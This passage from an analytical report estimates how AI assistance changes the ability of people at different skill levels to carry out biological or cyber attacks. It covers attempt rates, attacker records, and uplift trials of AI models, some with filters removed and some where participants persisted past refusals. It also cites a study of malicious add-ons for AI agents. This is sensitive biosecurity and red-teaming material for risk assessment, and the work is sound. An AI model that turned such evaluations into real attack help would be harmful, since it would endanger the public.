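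The model accounts for perseverance in the laboratory success rate. The median survey estimates of the chance that someone with a STEM bachelor's degree would succeed were 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. The table combines these estimates with the 1/t curve, on the assumption that nobody succeeds in under three months.

| Effort before giving up | Share of those who try | Chance of success | Contribution to overall rate |
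|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 68% | 0% | 0 |
| 3 to 6 months | 16% | 0.8% | 0.13% |
| 6 to 12 months | 8% | 3.5% | 0.28% |
| 12 months or more | 8% | 7% | 0.56% |
| All | 100% | | 0.97% |

That rate is close to the model's 1%, and more than half of it comes from the most persistent twelfth. If everyone with a STEM bachelor's degree persisted for a year, the rate would be 7%, and 1.4 million of them would count as able in the laboratory instead of 200,000. The number of "able" people therefore depends partly on motivation.

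AI could raise the overall success rate by saving time. If people could do in three months what now takes twelve, everyone who lasted three months would have at least a 7% chance, and the overall rate would rise to about 2.2% even if nobody persisted longer. Righetti infers that, to make a large difference, an AI model would have to help people who give up after three to six months, because most novices who try would stop then. The risk model uses the same persistence curve for every group, although PhDs might well persist longer because they have better reason to expect success.

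### What a degree leaves out

Education is a convenient proxy for skill because governments count degrees, though Righetti acknowledges that people could be sorted by wealth or initiative instead. A degree is also weak evidence of what someone has done since earning it. Sorting by degree classes a laboratory technician with ten years' experience but no doctorate as a novice, and a biochemist who has not done lab work since 2005 as an expert. A World Health Organization working group concluded in 2015 that a skilled technician, or undergraduates who already worked with viruses, could recreate even a virus that specialists consider much harder to make than influenza.

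Such people matter because anyone a modest uplift makes able was probably already near the top of their group. Suppose that laboratory skill within each of the three groups follows a normal curve, and that AI raises everyone by half of their own group's standard deviation:

| | PhDs | STEM bachelors | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able in the laboratory without AI | 30,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Able with AI | 55,000 | 680,000 | 530,000 |
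| Newly able | 25,000 | 480,000 | 430,000 |

All the newly able STEM bachelors come from the top 3.4% of their group. A random sample of 100 STEM bachelors would contain two or three of them. The estimates in the column for others are even less reliable because they depend on the far tail of the curve.

The 1% might instead mean that anyone with a STEM bachelor's degree would succeed one time in a hundred. There would then be no small group of unusually capable graduates, and the number of successes would depend mainly on how many people tried and how often. The interviews suggest that the truth is a mixture of the two interpretations. Several experts said that talent varies widely and that some beginners learn very fast, but one also described a crucial stage at which some doctoral students succeed on the first try and others don't.

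### Past attackers and what they knew

Few people have tried to use biological weapons, and fewer have succeeded. Righetti draws on the Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Database, which records 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, 263 of them successful. Individuals seeking biological agents succeeded less often, in 10 of 48 attempts. Obtaining an agent is far easier than causing mass death with it. By one count, biological attacks killed nine people from 1970 to 2019, five of them in the American anthrax letters of 2001.

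Only 13 of those 48 attempts involved something other than a toxin. The attacker's education is unknown in about half of the 13, and at least half of the remaining attackers had been to university. That is only three or four people, too few to show how skill is related to interest in biological weapons.

The individual cases are more informative. Righetti regards four people as reasonably close to the attacker in the model:

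- Seiichi Endo, the virologist who led the biological work of the cult Aum Shinrikyo
- Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher whom the FBI suspected of sending the 2001 letters
- Ted Kaczynski, a former professor who spent years sending bombs by post
- Eric Harris, one of the two Columbine school shooters, who wrote of hating humanity

Endo and Ivins were trained biologists, Kaczynski was highly educated in another field, and Harris was a teenager. Only Ivins is thought to have had both the skill and ready access to the materials. Aum had money and staff but gave up on biological weapons and turned to nerve gas. One study of the cult attributes one of its failures to a lack of hands-on skill, and reports that a skilled researcher needed six months in a leading laboratory to learn the procedure involved.

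Al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which do not spread from person to person and so are less likely to kill a group's own supporters. A lone attacker may have fewer people they want to avoid killing.

### How often people at each level try

Righetti assumes that 0.3 in every million PhDs would make a serious attempt in a given year, meaning at least a month of sustained effort. The assumed rate is 0.03 per million for people with a STEM bachelor's degree and 0.01 per million for others. For the first two groups, the high end of the range is 100 times the low end.

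Attempts like this are too rare to count, so the report compares them with other kinds of violence. The first two rates below are per million people with a STEM bachelor's degree, the next two are per million American adults, and the last is per million airline pilots.

| Comparison | Rate per million a year |
|---|---|
| Pursuit of biological agents other than toxins, 1993–2024 | 0.01 |
| Cases that might have turned to epidemic agents, 1970–2024 | 0.002 |
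| Plots to assassinate a US president since 1945 | 0.0025 |
| Public mass shootings in the US, 1976–2018 | 0.015 |
| Murder-suicide by airline pilots, 1970–2024 | 0.3 |

The assumed rates are high compared with most of these. The 32 assassination plots among some 175 million adults over almost 80 years work out to 0.0025 per million, the figure implied in the appendix. The main text of the report gives about 0.1 per million, which is probably a slip and makes the model's 0.03 for STEM bachelors look moderate. The appendix also arrives at an attempt rate of 0.001 per million, a thirtieth of what the model uses for STEM bachelors. Righetti expects epidemic terrorism to be at least ten times rarer than murder-suicide by pilots, but the model's rate for PhDs is the same as the pilots' rate.

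Another check is to apply the rates to everyone in each group. That gives 0.05 attempts a year by PhDs, 0.6 by people with STEM bachelor's degrees and 2 by others, or about 80 worldwide in 30 years. Righetti reads the record as showing two attempts in 30 years by people with STEM degrees, while the model's rate implies 18. The model applies the rates only to people who could succeed, and they may try more often than others with the same degree, which would explain some of the gap.

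Unrecorded attempts could explain more of it. The United States has had about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin this century, roughly one every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. If other biological plots go unreported to the same extent, the assumed rates are about right. But a ricin attack is much easier to attempt than one with an epidemic virus, so it probably attracts many more half-hearted plotters.

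Eleven reviewers, six biosecurity specialists and five superforecasters, did not think the rates were too high. The median superforecaster's range for STEM bachelors was about three times higher than Righetti's. The reviewers had seen Righetti's numbers before giving their own, which may have moved their answers closer to Righetti's.

### Whether ability and motive go together

PhDs are about a fifth of the people who could carry out the attack, but because they attempt it at ten times the rate of STEM bachelors, they would be behind roughly three-quarters of the attacks. If all groups attempted at the same rate, PhDs' share of attacks would fall to about a fifth.

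Righetti expects experts to try more often because they are more aware that such an attack is possible and more likely to succeed. Even someone who badly wants the result would see little point in a year's work for a 1% chance of success, but might consider three months' work for a 20% chance worthwhile. Respondents to the larger survey also put PhDs' attempt rate orders of magnitude above everyone else's, though some answers were so high that Righetti suspected the respondents had misread the question.

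Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that the ability and the motive to cause mass harm rarely coincide. He reasons that a person able to cause a plague has probably spent years in disciplined training and has a career to lose, while the people who most want to kill at random tend to lack the skill and patience. In his view, the world has been relying on this lucky mismatch, and AI could end it by giving an angry loner the abilities of a virologist.

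The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Amodei describes who wants to cause mass harm and Righetti estimates who tries. Suppose one novice in a million wants to cause an epidemic and 1% of those think it worth attempting, so that 0.01 per million try. Suppose also that one expert in two million wants to and 60% of those think it worth attempting, so that 0.3 per million try. The experts' attempt rate is then thirty times the novices', even though the desire is rarer among experts. If AI made the novices as confident as the experts, the novices' attempt rate would rise to 0.6 per million, twice the experts'.

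So the low attempt rate among novices today is reassuring only if it reflects a lack of desire. If novices rarely try because they expect to fail, better tools would raise the rate. Righetti partly accounts for this by doubling the attempt rates of STEM bachelors and others in the scenarios with capable AI, whereas the novices' rate in the example above rose sixtyfold.

Airline pilots offer some evidence on whether training and a good career protect against mass murder. Airlines select and monitor pilots, who have a great deal to lose, yet pilots have deliberately crashed passenger aircraft about once a decade. Per person, that is well above the rate at which American adults commit public mass shootings. But a pilot already at the controls needs no preparation, and in many cases the main aim was probably suicide. The comparison suggests that some respectable professionals would commit mass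 murder if the means were at hand, but it doesn't show how many would work for months to do so.

Mass shootings and bombings support Amodei's position, since they show that some people without special skills want to kill strangers. But most terrorists want attention for a cause, and explosives or guns serve that purpose with much less effort. They would probably use a virus only if it became both feasible and more attractive than the alternatives. Interest in particular methods also comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s, so an attempt rate averaged over decades may poorly predict the rate in any one year.

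### Measuring the skill of hackers

There is more data on hacking than on biological terrorism, and some of the best comes from bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) reports that the number of flaws each researcher found in a programme had a power-law tail, with an exponent of 1.63. For every 100 researchers who found more than a given number of flaws, about 32 found more than twice that number and only two or three found more than ten times that number. The pattern held only up to around 40 flaws.

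On a different platform, the number of disclosures per hacker was also very uneven. *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities* (2018) finds that a log-normal curve fits slightly better than a power law. About 19% of the hackers had disclosed only one flaw.

The choice between the log-normal and the power law matters for the same reason as the earlier choice between the normal and the logistic. On a logarithmic scale, the log-normal is a normal curve, while the power law falls by the same factor with every step, as the logistic does far from its centre. The power law therefore allows for more exceptional hackers.

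The number of flaws someone finds is also an imperfect measure of their skill, because they may find many by working at it full time or looking for easy ones. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) found that higher rewards in a live programme led to more discoveries of high-value bugs. This was presumably because hackers tried harder or moved over from programmes that paid less, rather than because they had become more skilled.

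People on criminal forums are closer to the population of interest. One collection, CrimeBB, holds more than 54 million posts from sixteen underground forums. *Cream Skimming the Underground* (2023) uses CrimeBB and describes forums that offer everything from beginners' lessons to working tools, some free, that people with little skill can use in attacks. Forum data therefore include both people who can build tools and people who can only run them.

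Researchers have mostly separated experts from other users by looking at what they write. *Predicting enterprise cyber incidents using social network analysis* (2018) treats users as experts if they have a history of mentioning catalogued software vulnerabilities, and *Mining user interaction patterns in the darkweb to predict enterprise cyber incidents* (2019) also requires that their posts attract replies. Both use these experts to help predict attacks. A rough division into two classes is enough for that purpose, but it doesn't show how skill is distributed across users. Counts of people are also unreliable because many users have several profiles.

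People who are well known on a forum are not necessarily good at crime. *Under the Underground* (2018) cites a study of ten cybercriminals who worked together, in which the most popular one did not control the most botnets (networks of hijacked computers). The most capable people may also have good reasons to post little.

A newer approach is to grade what attackers make. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) examined 157 malicious add-ons for AI agents and rated 16% as basic, 78% as intermediate and 6% as advanced. These ratings cluster in the middle, unlike the long-tailed distribution in bug bounties. On average, the advanced add-ons covered about five of the six stages of an attack, and the basic ones little more than one. The ratings don't show that most attackers have intermediate skill, because they describe add-ons rather than people. One person can publish many add-ons, copy a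 better programmer's work or have an AI write the code, and the sample leaves out people whose add-ons never worked.

Capture-the-flag competitions, in which participants solve hacking puzzles for points, avoid some of these problems because everyone gets the same tasks and the scoreboard shows failures too. However, they still attract enthusiasts and often score teams rather than individuals. Their rankings also give only an order, so the gap in skill between first and tenth place may be larger or smaller than the gap between tenth and thousandth.

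### Time as a measure of skill

Some security models express skill as the time an attacker needs to break in. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey, describes a 2006 model by McQueen and colleagues that splits an attack into phases. The model treats the time each phase takes as random, using a mixture of exponential, gamma and beta-like distributions that depend on the target's known weaknesses and the attacker's skill. A later model by Leversage and Byres, reviewed in *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019), sorts attackers into three skill levels and estimates an average time for each.

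These distributions describe times, and the models take the attacker's skill as an input, so neither gives the number of attackers at each skill level. According to *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023), analysts can get the other inputs from standard severity scores for software flaws, but have to supply the skill level themselves.

The models are still useful here because they connect skill to perseverance. If the time to break in follows an exponential distribution with an average of m days, the chance of success within t days is:

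p = 1 − e^(−t/m)

If every attacker gives up after 10 days, an expert who needs 5 days on average succeeds 86% of the time, and a novice who needs 50 succeeds 18% of the time. If AI halves the time for both, the expert's rate rises to 98% and the novice's to 33%. The novice gains more in both absolute and relative terms, because the expert already succeeded most of the time. For a much harder target, where the expert needs 100 days and the novice 1,000, halving the time raises the expert's rate from about 10% to 18% and the novice's from 1% to 2%. Both rates roughly double, so the expert gains more percentage points.

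Speed also helps attackers to avoid detection, since a long intrusion gives defenders more time to notice it.

### People missing from the records

Nearly all these sources record people who achieved something or got caught. Suppose 1,000 novices and 50 experts attempt an attack, and 1% of the novices and 60% of the experts succeed. A database of successful attacks would contain 10 novices and 30 experts. An analyst relying on it would conclude that three-quarters of attackers are experts, when the true share is under 5%. The database would also omit the 990 novices who failed, many of whom could succeed with help from AI.

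Concealment biases the records in the other direction. If the experts in that example hid two-thirds of their successes and the novices hid none, the database would show 10 of each. Arrest records overrepresent careless attackers even more. Righetti cites studies that found many lone terrorists gave their plans away beforehand (76% in one sample), but researchers know about these people partly because they were indiscreet. Local police in the United States do not have to report plots they stop, so some failures are also missing from the records.

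Attackers are not a random sample of people with their qualifications, so even a perfect census of skill would not show how skilled they are. A STEM graduate who decides to cause an epidemic may be more erratic than the average graduate, and so have less than a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding. Or the few who attempt something so difficult may be unusually determined. One study of lone attackers found that the most independent of them planned for longer and sought more destructive weapons. Bug bounty hunters differ from criminals because they have found a legal way to earn money from the same skill.

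## Trials that measure AI uplift at different skill levels

A randomised controlled trial measures how much AI helps by assigning people at random to work with or without it. If the groups are large enough, a clear gap between their results is probably due to the AI. This is a more direct measure than records of past attackers, which give little evidence of what the same people could have done with AI. Most trials of misuse have tested only one skill level, and the few that compared skill levels had small groups.

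### Novice and technical hackers

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, commissioned RAND to find out how much chatbots help people below expert level carry out cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The 157 participants were given three simulated attacks, each made up of a chain of challenges. Only half of the participants had AI models, which included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

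On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, so chance alone could plausibly have produced them.

The 13-point difference between the two uplifts, 18 and 5 points, is therefore weak evidence of skill-levelling. If the participants were split evenly by skill and by access to AI, there would be about 39 people in each of the four combinations. If about half of each combination could finish the chain, the margin of error would be about 22 points either way for each skill group's uplift and about 31 points for the difference between the two uplifts.

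AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. If so, AI may help novices partly by keeping them from giving up, which would matter if most would-be attackers quit early, as Righetti expects.

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, though neither figure was statistically significant. If AI also helped some slower people finish who would otherwise have failed, these figures would understate the time it saved.

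The models had their safeguards on. Half of the people with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. People able to remove the safeguards, or using a model without any, might have gained more.

A smaller study, *Script Kiddie Uplift*, also found that novices made more partial progress with AI help (a "script kiddie" is someone who attacks with tools they could not write). In the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight hacking tasks, and those who received AI-written code got nearly one step further on average. RAND's trial measured what people could do with the chatbots of 2025. AI agents have since solved all of its challenges, according to *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026).

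### Beginners in a biology laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial of AI help with hands-on biology, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete five tasks modelled on the work of making a virus, using safe substitutes. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no technical instruction. One group had the internet, and the other also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

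Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered the success rate, left it unchanged or more than doubled it. A fivefold increase, which Vaccaro and colleagues suggest as the minimum for safety concern, is unlikely, at least for these models and users.

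The trial was too small to reliably detect a modest benefit because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they observed without AI, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the internet group, a gap just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 80% and 63%, a statistically significant gap. Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 stages, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In a pooled analysis of all five tasks, planned after the results were known, the estimated success rate on a typical task was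 about 1.4 times as high with AI, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues also tested whether some people gained more from AI than others, but only on the cell-growing task, because too few people completed the other tasks. They found no significant evidence that uplift depended on earlier experience with biology, earlier experience with language models, or nonverbal reasoning. But everyone in the trial was a novice, so the biology test compared people with almost no experience to people with slightly more, and could not show how much a trained biologist would gain.

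Higher reasoning scores went with higher odds of success in both groups, with an odds ratio of 1.95 without AI and 1.84 with it. The two ratios are nearly the same, and a direct test found no difference between them. Only the ratio without AI was statistically significant, but that does not show that AI made reasoning ability matter less.

### Novices and experts on written biology tasks

Novices gained much more from AI on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. The study came from Scale AI, which supplies AI training data, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Ten participants from fields such as philosophy and English answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had science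 or engineering backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one longer computing task, with or without AI.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. These figures appear to be odds ratios. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. Novices with AI scored higher on seven of the eight sets.

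Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets for which expert scores existed. On one virology test, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts scored 22%. On a molecular biology test, experts scored 33% and novices with AI scored 25%. The comparison favours the novices somewhat, because experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The experts also worked without AI, so the study shows that AI can help novices outscore experts who don't have it, but not how much experts would gain from using it.

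The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On the molecular biology test, a model alone scored 49%, nearly twice the score of novices using AI. Some of the novices' gain may therefore have come from passing on the model's answers, and they did not make full use of the model's ability. Novices using AI beat the models on one general test of very hard questions, but a few participants had found questions from that test online.

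AI gave no advantage in only one set, where everyone had received the scientific paper the task was based on. Novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper removed much of AI's potential benefit, since nobody had to find the relevant research. If so, specialists who already know the right paper should also gain less from this kind of help. The comparison is imperfect because the participants' instructions mistakenly omitted a required section and the models sometimes refused to help.

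### Why written and laboratory results differ

The two biology studies used many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the choice of models probably does not explain why their results differed. A novice can copy a written answer from a chatbot but has to carry out laboratory instructions by hand. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone do the work teaches more than reading about it.

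Novices also have trouble noticing when a model is wrong. On one of the harder laboratory tasks, novices with AI asked for materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts would recognise more of these mistakes and ask better questions. The novices may not have used the models fully, since 40% of those with AI never uploaded a photograph for it to examine. But those who used AI more did not do noticeably better on the cell-growing task.

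The laboratory and written results differ partly for statistical reasons. Participants had to complete three tasks to count as a success in the laboratory, while the written tests gave credit for each question. If AI had raised the success rate on each of three independent tasks from 40% to 50%, the share of participants completing all three would have nearly doubled, from 6.4% to 12.5%, but the trial would probably not have detected the increase.

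That cannot account for the whole gap, because the upper end of the laboratory trial's range for a typical task was a ratio of 2.62, below the ratio of 3.5 for written accuracy. Manual work seems to have limited how much novices gained. Experts already have the manual skill, so the same advice could help them more in a laboratory than on paper, but neither study tested that.

### Two early studies with opposite results

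In 2024, OpenAI and Meta each ran a study that compared novices with experts. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students on written tasks about creating a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Meta asked 62 of its employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half novices, to attempt one hacking challenge without AI and then a similar one with Llama 3.

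| Study | Less skilled group's change with AI | More skilled group's change with AI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, accuracy out of 10 | +0.25 | +0.88 |
| OpenAI, completeness out of 10 | +0.41 | +0.82 |
| Meta, attack phases completed | +22% | −6% |
| Aguirre and colleagues, easiest attack completed | +18 points | +5 points |

Experts gained more than novices in OpenAI's biology study, while novices gained more in Meta's hacking study. Neither company found a statistically significant uplift for either group, so the results do not establish that AI helps experts more in biology and novices more in hacking. Everyone in Meta's study also worked without AI first, so practice could have improved their later scores with AI. The models tested are now more than two years old, so the results are a poor guide to how much current models would help each group.

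### PhD-level scientists in 2026

Few developers have published trials with people. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial for only one of seven AI companies, Anthropic. That trial had 8 to 10 people in each group, and they spent up to two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon. *Human uplift trials* listed none for OpenAI or Meta, whose 2024 studies had tested earlier models.

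Anthropic's more recent trials have tested more skilled participants. The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 describes a trial in which PhD-level biologists had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virus. None had a background in weapons or defence. Six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. Graders counted how many of 18 possible critical errors each protocol contained. Any one of these errors would have made the procedure fail.

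Biologists using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors in their protocols, compared with 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6. They also did significantly better than those with only the internet. No participant wrote a protocol that would have worked. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 errors in five runs without a human participant, about the same as the biologists who used it. A doctorate may therefore have added little to what the model could do alone on this written task.

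Specialists did better in a different exercise. Ten PhD-level biologists with Mythos Preview tried to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Experts in virology or biological defence, with the same model, consistently produced largely feasible plans. Anthropic calls the model a "force-multiplier of existing capabilities". But the specialists might have produced feasible plans without it, so the gap between the two groups does not show that the model helped specialists more.

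Several of the specialists thought the model helped most in subjects the user knew least about. One warned that it might only seem that way, because people are worse at spotting errors outside their own field. This problem affects any study that asks people how much AI helped them.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported a trial in which seven PhD chemists used Claude Mythos 5 and three had only the internet. Anthropic counts these chemists as non-experts, presumably because they were not weapons specialists. Those with the model did better, but the comparison is weak because only three people worked without it. Anthropic also concluded from its chemistry tests that the model provided more capability to people with more expertise. This conclusion describes how well people did with AI. Anthropic would have had to measure how well people at each skill level did without it to show that experts also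 gained more.

The same limitation applies to an exercise in which biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, designed a defence against a crop disease. Three teams had a plant disease specialist and three had a general microbiologist. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. If expertise made no difference, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. But no team worked without AI, so the exercise did not show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

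Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 and published the results in September 2026. This time the two specialist teams scored slightly higher than the three generalist teams, although graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. The specialists still noticed technical problems that the model had missed. In a separate test, Anthropic's own science fellows used the model to plan an attack, and graders called their plans only marginally feasible. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans.

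These results suggest that AI can narrow the gap between a general biologist and a specialist, at least on written tasks. They don't show whether it does the same for people with less training, who may not notice when a plan has gone wrong.

### Skill-levelling in ordinary work

Much of the evidence that AI narrows skill gaps comes from workplaces. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied about 5,000 customer support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant. With the assistant, agents solved 14% more problems per hour on average. The least experienced and least skilled agents solved 34% more, while the most experienced hardly improved. The assistant had learned from the company's past conversations, so it could pass on the best agents' methods to everyone else.

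*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023) reports a randomised trial of GPT-4 with 758 management consultants. On tasks within the model's abilities, consultants who had scored below average on an earlier task improved the quality of their work by 43% with GPT-4, while those who had scored above average improved by 17%. On a task chosen to be beyond the model's abilities, consultants with GPT-4 were less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

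Stronger performers gained more in a trial with small-business owners in Kenya. Otis and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2023), gave some of the owners an AI adviser and found no effect on average. Results improved by more than 15% for owners whose businesses had been doing well, but fell by nearly 10% for those with weaker businesses. The owners had to decide which problems to raise and which suggestions to follow, so poor judgement could lead to losses.

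Attackers are often in a situation more like that of the Kenyan business owners than that of the support agents. Support agents answer familiar questions and quickly learn whether the answer worked, while someone attempting a biological attack would have to choose among plausible plans with little feedback. Similarly, in Anthropic's usage data, people who understood more about a task got better work from its coding agents. But some cybercrime, such as writing deceptive emails, is routine, and the pattern there could be closer to the one in customer support.

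### Whether novices are the wrong people to test

Critics of novice trials argue that experts will get dangerous help from a model sooner than novices will. Experts know what to ask, can reject bad advice, and may lack only one or two pieces of knowledge. By the time an AI model could guide a beginner through a whole laboratory procedure, trained people might have been using earlier models for years to get past particular obstacles. Critics also point out that several of the best-known biological attackers and plotters were trained scientists, including Aum Shinrikyo's virologist.

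A small uplift first helps people just below the skill threshold, many of whom have relevant training, so this argument holds even if experts gain no more than novices. A trial of complete beginners could find no uplift even while AI was helping people near the threshold.

There are far more novices than experts, as people usually reply, so AI could make more novices able to attack even if it helped them much less. If AI raised the share of able people by 10 percentage points among Righetti's 150,000 biology PhDs and by 0.1 points among the 20 million people with science or engineering bachelor's degrees, it would add 15,000 able PhDs and 20,000 able graduates. But the PhDs might still account for most of the added attacks, because Righetti assumes PhDs attempt attacks at ten times the graduates' rate.

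The reply gives a good reason to worry about novices, but it also weakens the case for relying on novice trials. If a gain of 0.1 percentage points matters because there are so many novices, a trial has to be able to detect a gain that small. Starting from Righetti's 1% success rate for graduates, it would need about 160,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. A trial of 153 people can rule out only very large gains among novices, and smaller gains could still matter across 20 million people.

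Experts are harder to test because they are scarce and their abilities vary widely. A researcher three years past a PhD and a professor with twenty years in virology are both experts, and a random split of a small group could easily put the stronger ones on one side. Some critics therefore propose comparing each expert's own performance with and without AI. Each expert would do two different tasks of similar difficulty, one with the internet alone and one with AI, and half of them would start with AI.

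This design, called a crossover trial, can require far fewer participants than a trial with separate groups. If the correlation between a person's scores on two similar tasks is r, it needs (1 − r)/2 times as many people to estimate the average uplift with the same precision. With a correlation of 0.8, 20 experts in a crossover trial would give as precise an estimate as 200 experts in separate groups.

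A crossover trial, in which each participant works one round with AI and one without, works best for short tasks. Experts who start with AI may do better in the second round because of what they learned from it in the first. An eight-week project would take sixteen weeks, and the researchers would need two equally hard versions of it. A crossover trial also wouldn't make the volunteers more like the few experts who might attack.

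### How the difficulty of a task changes the result

A trial can show skill-levelling or its opposite just because its task is easy or hard. If almost nobody succeeds at the task, a real improvement may not show up in the success rate (a floor effect). If nearly everyone succeeds without AI, the rate has little room to rise (a ceiling effect).

In this hypothetical trial, AI adds half a point of skill to everyone. Intermediates are two points more skilled than beginners, and specialists are two points more skilled than intermediates. Task difficulty also rises in steps of two points. A person whose skill equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and the success rate rises with skill minus difficulty along a cumulative normal curve with a standard deviation of one point. The table gives success rates without and with AI.

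| | Easy task | Medium task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 50% → 69% | 2% → 7% | 0.003% → 0.02% |
| Intermediates | 98% → 99% | 50% → 69% | 2% → 7% |
| Specialists | almost 100% in both cases | 98% → 99% | 50% → 69% |

Only the beginners gain much on the easy task, so the AI seems to narrow the skill gap. On the hard task, the same AI seems to widen it, since specialists gain 19 percentage points and beginners almost nothing. Relative uplift is largest for beginners on every task. It is about sevenfold on the hard task, but detecting it would require a trial with tens of thousands of beginners.

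This could explain part of RAND's result. Novices gained more on the easiest attack, where technical participants may have had less room to improve. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, so they provided little evidence about either group. The trial did not include specialists, who might have found those attacks about the right difficulty.

Scoring partial progress, as the laboratory trial did with its 22 stages, reduces the floor effect. These scores are useful for estimating risk only if people who get further are also more likely to finish. A beginner who reaches the fourth stage of an attack instead of the second has still done no damage and might never get past it.

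### Why few trials can estimate a curve

A trial that tests only beginners and specialists could find equal uplift in both groups and miss a larger gain among people with some training. Detecting that gain takes at least three skill levels, with enough people at each level working with and without AI.

Detecting a difference in uplift between two equal groups takes four times as many participants as detecting an average uplift of the same size. This is because the margin of error on the difference is twice as large, and it shrinks with the square root of the number of participants. If half the participants succeeded, a trial would need about 1,900 people for an 80% chance of detecting the 13-point difference that RAND observed, and about 3,100 for the 95% chance that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend in safety studies.

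Researchers could learn more from smaller trials by measuring each person's baseline skill on a scale instead of grouping people by academic degree. They would have to measure it separately from the trial. If they instead scored everyone once without AI and once with it, and plotted each person's gain against their first score, the weakest people would seem to improve even if the AI did nothing, because some of them would have scored low the first time through bad luck. For example, if 30% of the variation in scores were luck, people who first scored 10 points below average would, on average, score only 7 points below average on an equally hard second test, an apparent gain of 3 points.

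Models also change faster than researchers can test people. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026, while RAND's trial ended in January 2026 and its results appeared in May. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to learn how scores on standard AI tests relate to uplift, then predicting the uplift from each new model and testing people only when the prediction is worrying. Predicting uplift by skill level this way would require past trials that measured it at several levels, and almost none exist. The method would also have to account for the possibility that models' test scores improve much faster than novices' laboratory work.

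## Hacking competitions and AI agents that work alone

Hacking competitions produce evidence faster than trials do, because hundreds of teams attempt the same tasks over a few days and some now use AI agents. But teams choose whether to use AI, so any difference in their results could come from the AI or from the kind of team that chose it.

### The NeuroGrid competition

In November 2025, Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training, ran a 72-hour capture-the-flag contest called NeuroGrid. The company's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 human-only teams. Each team attempted at least one of the 36 challenges, which were set at four levels of difficulty.

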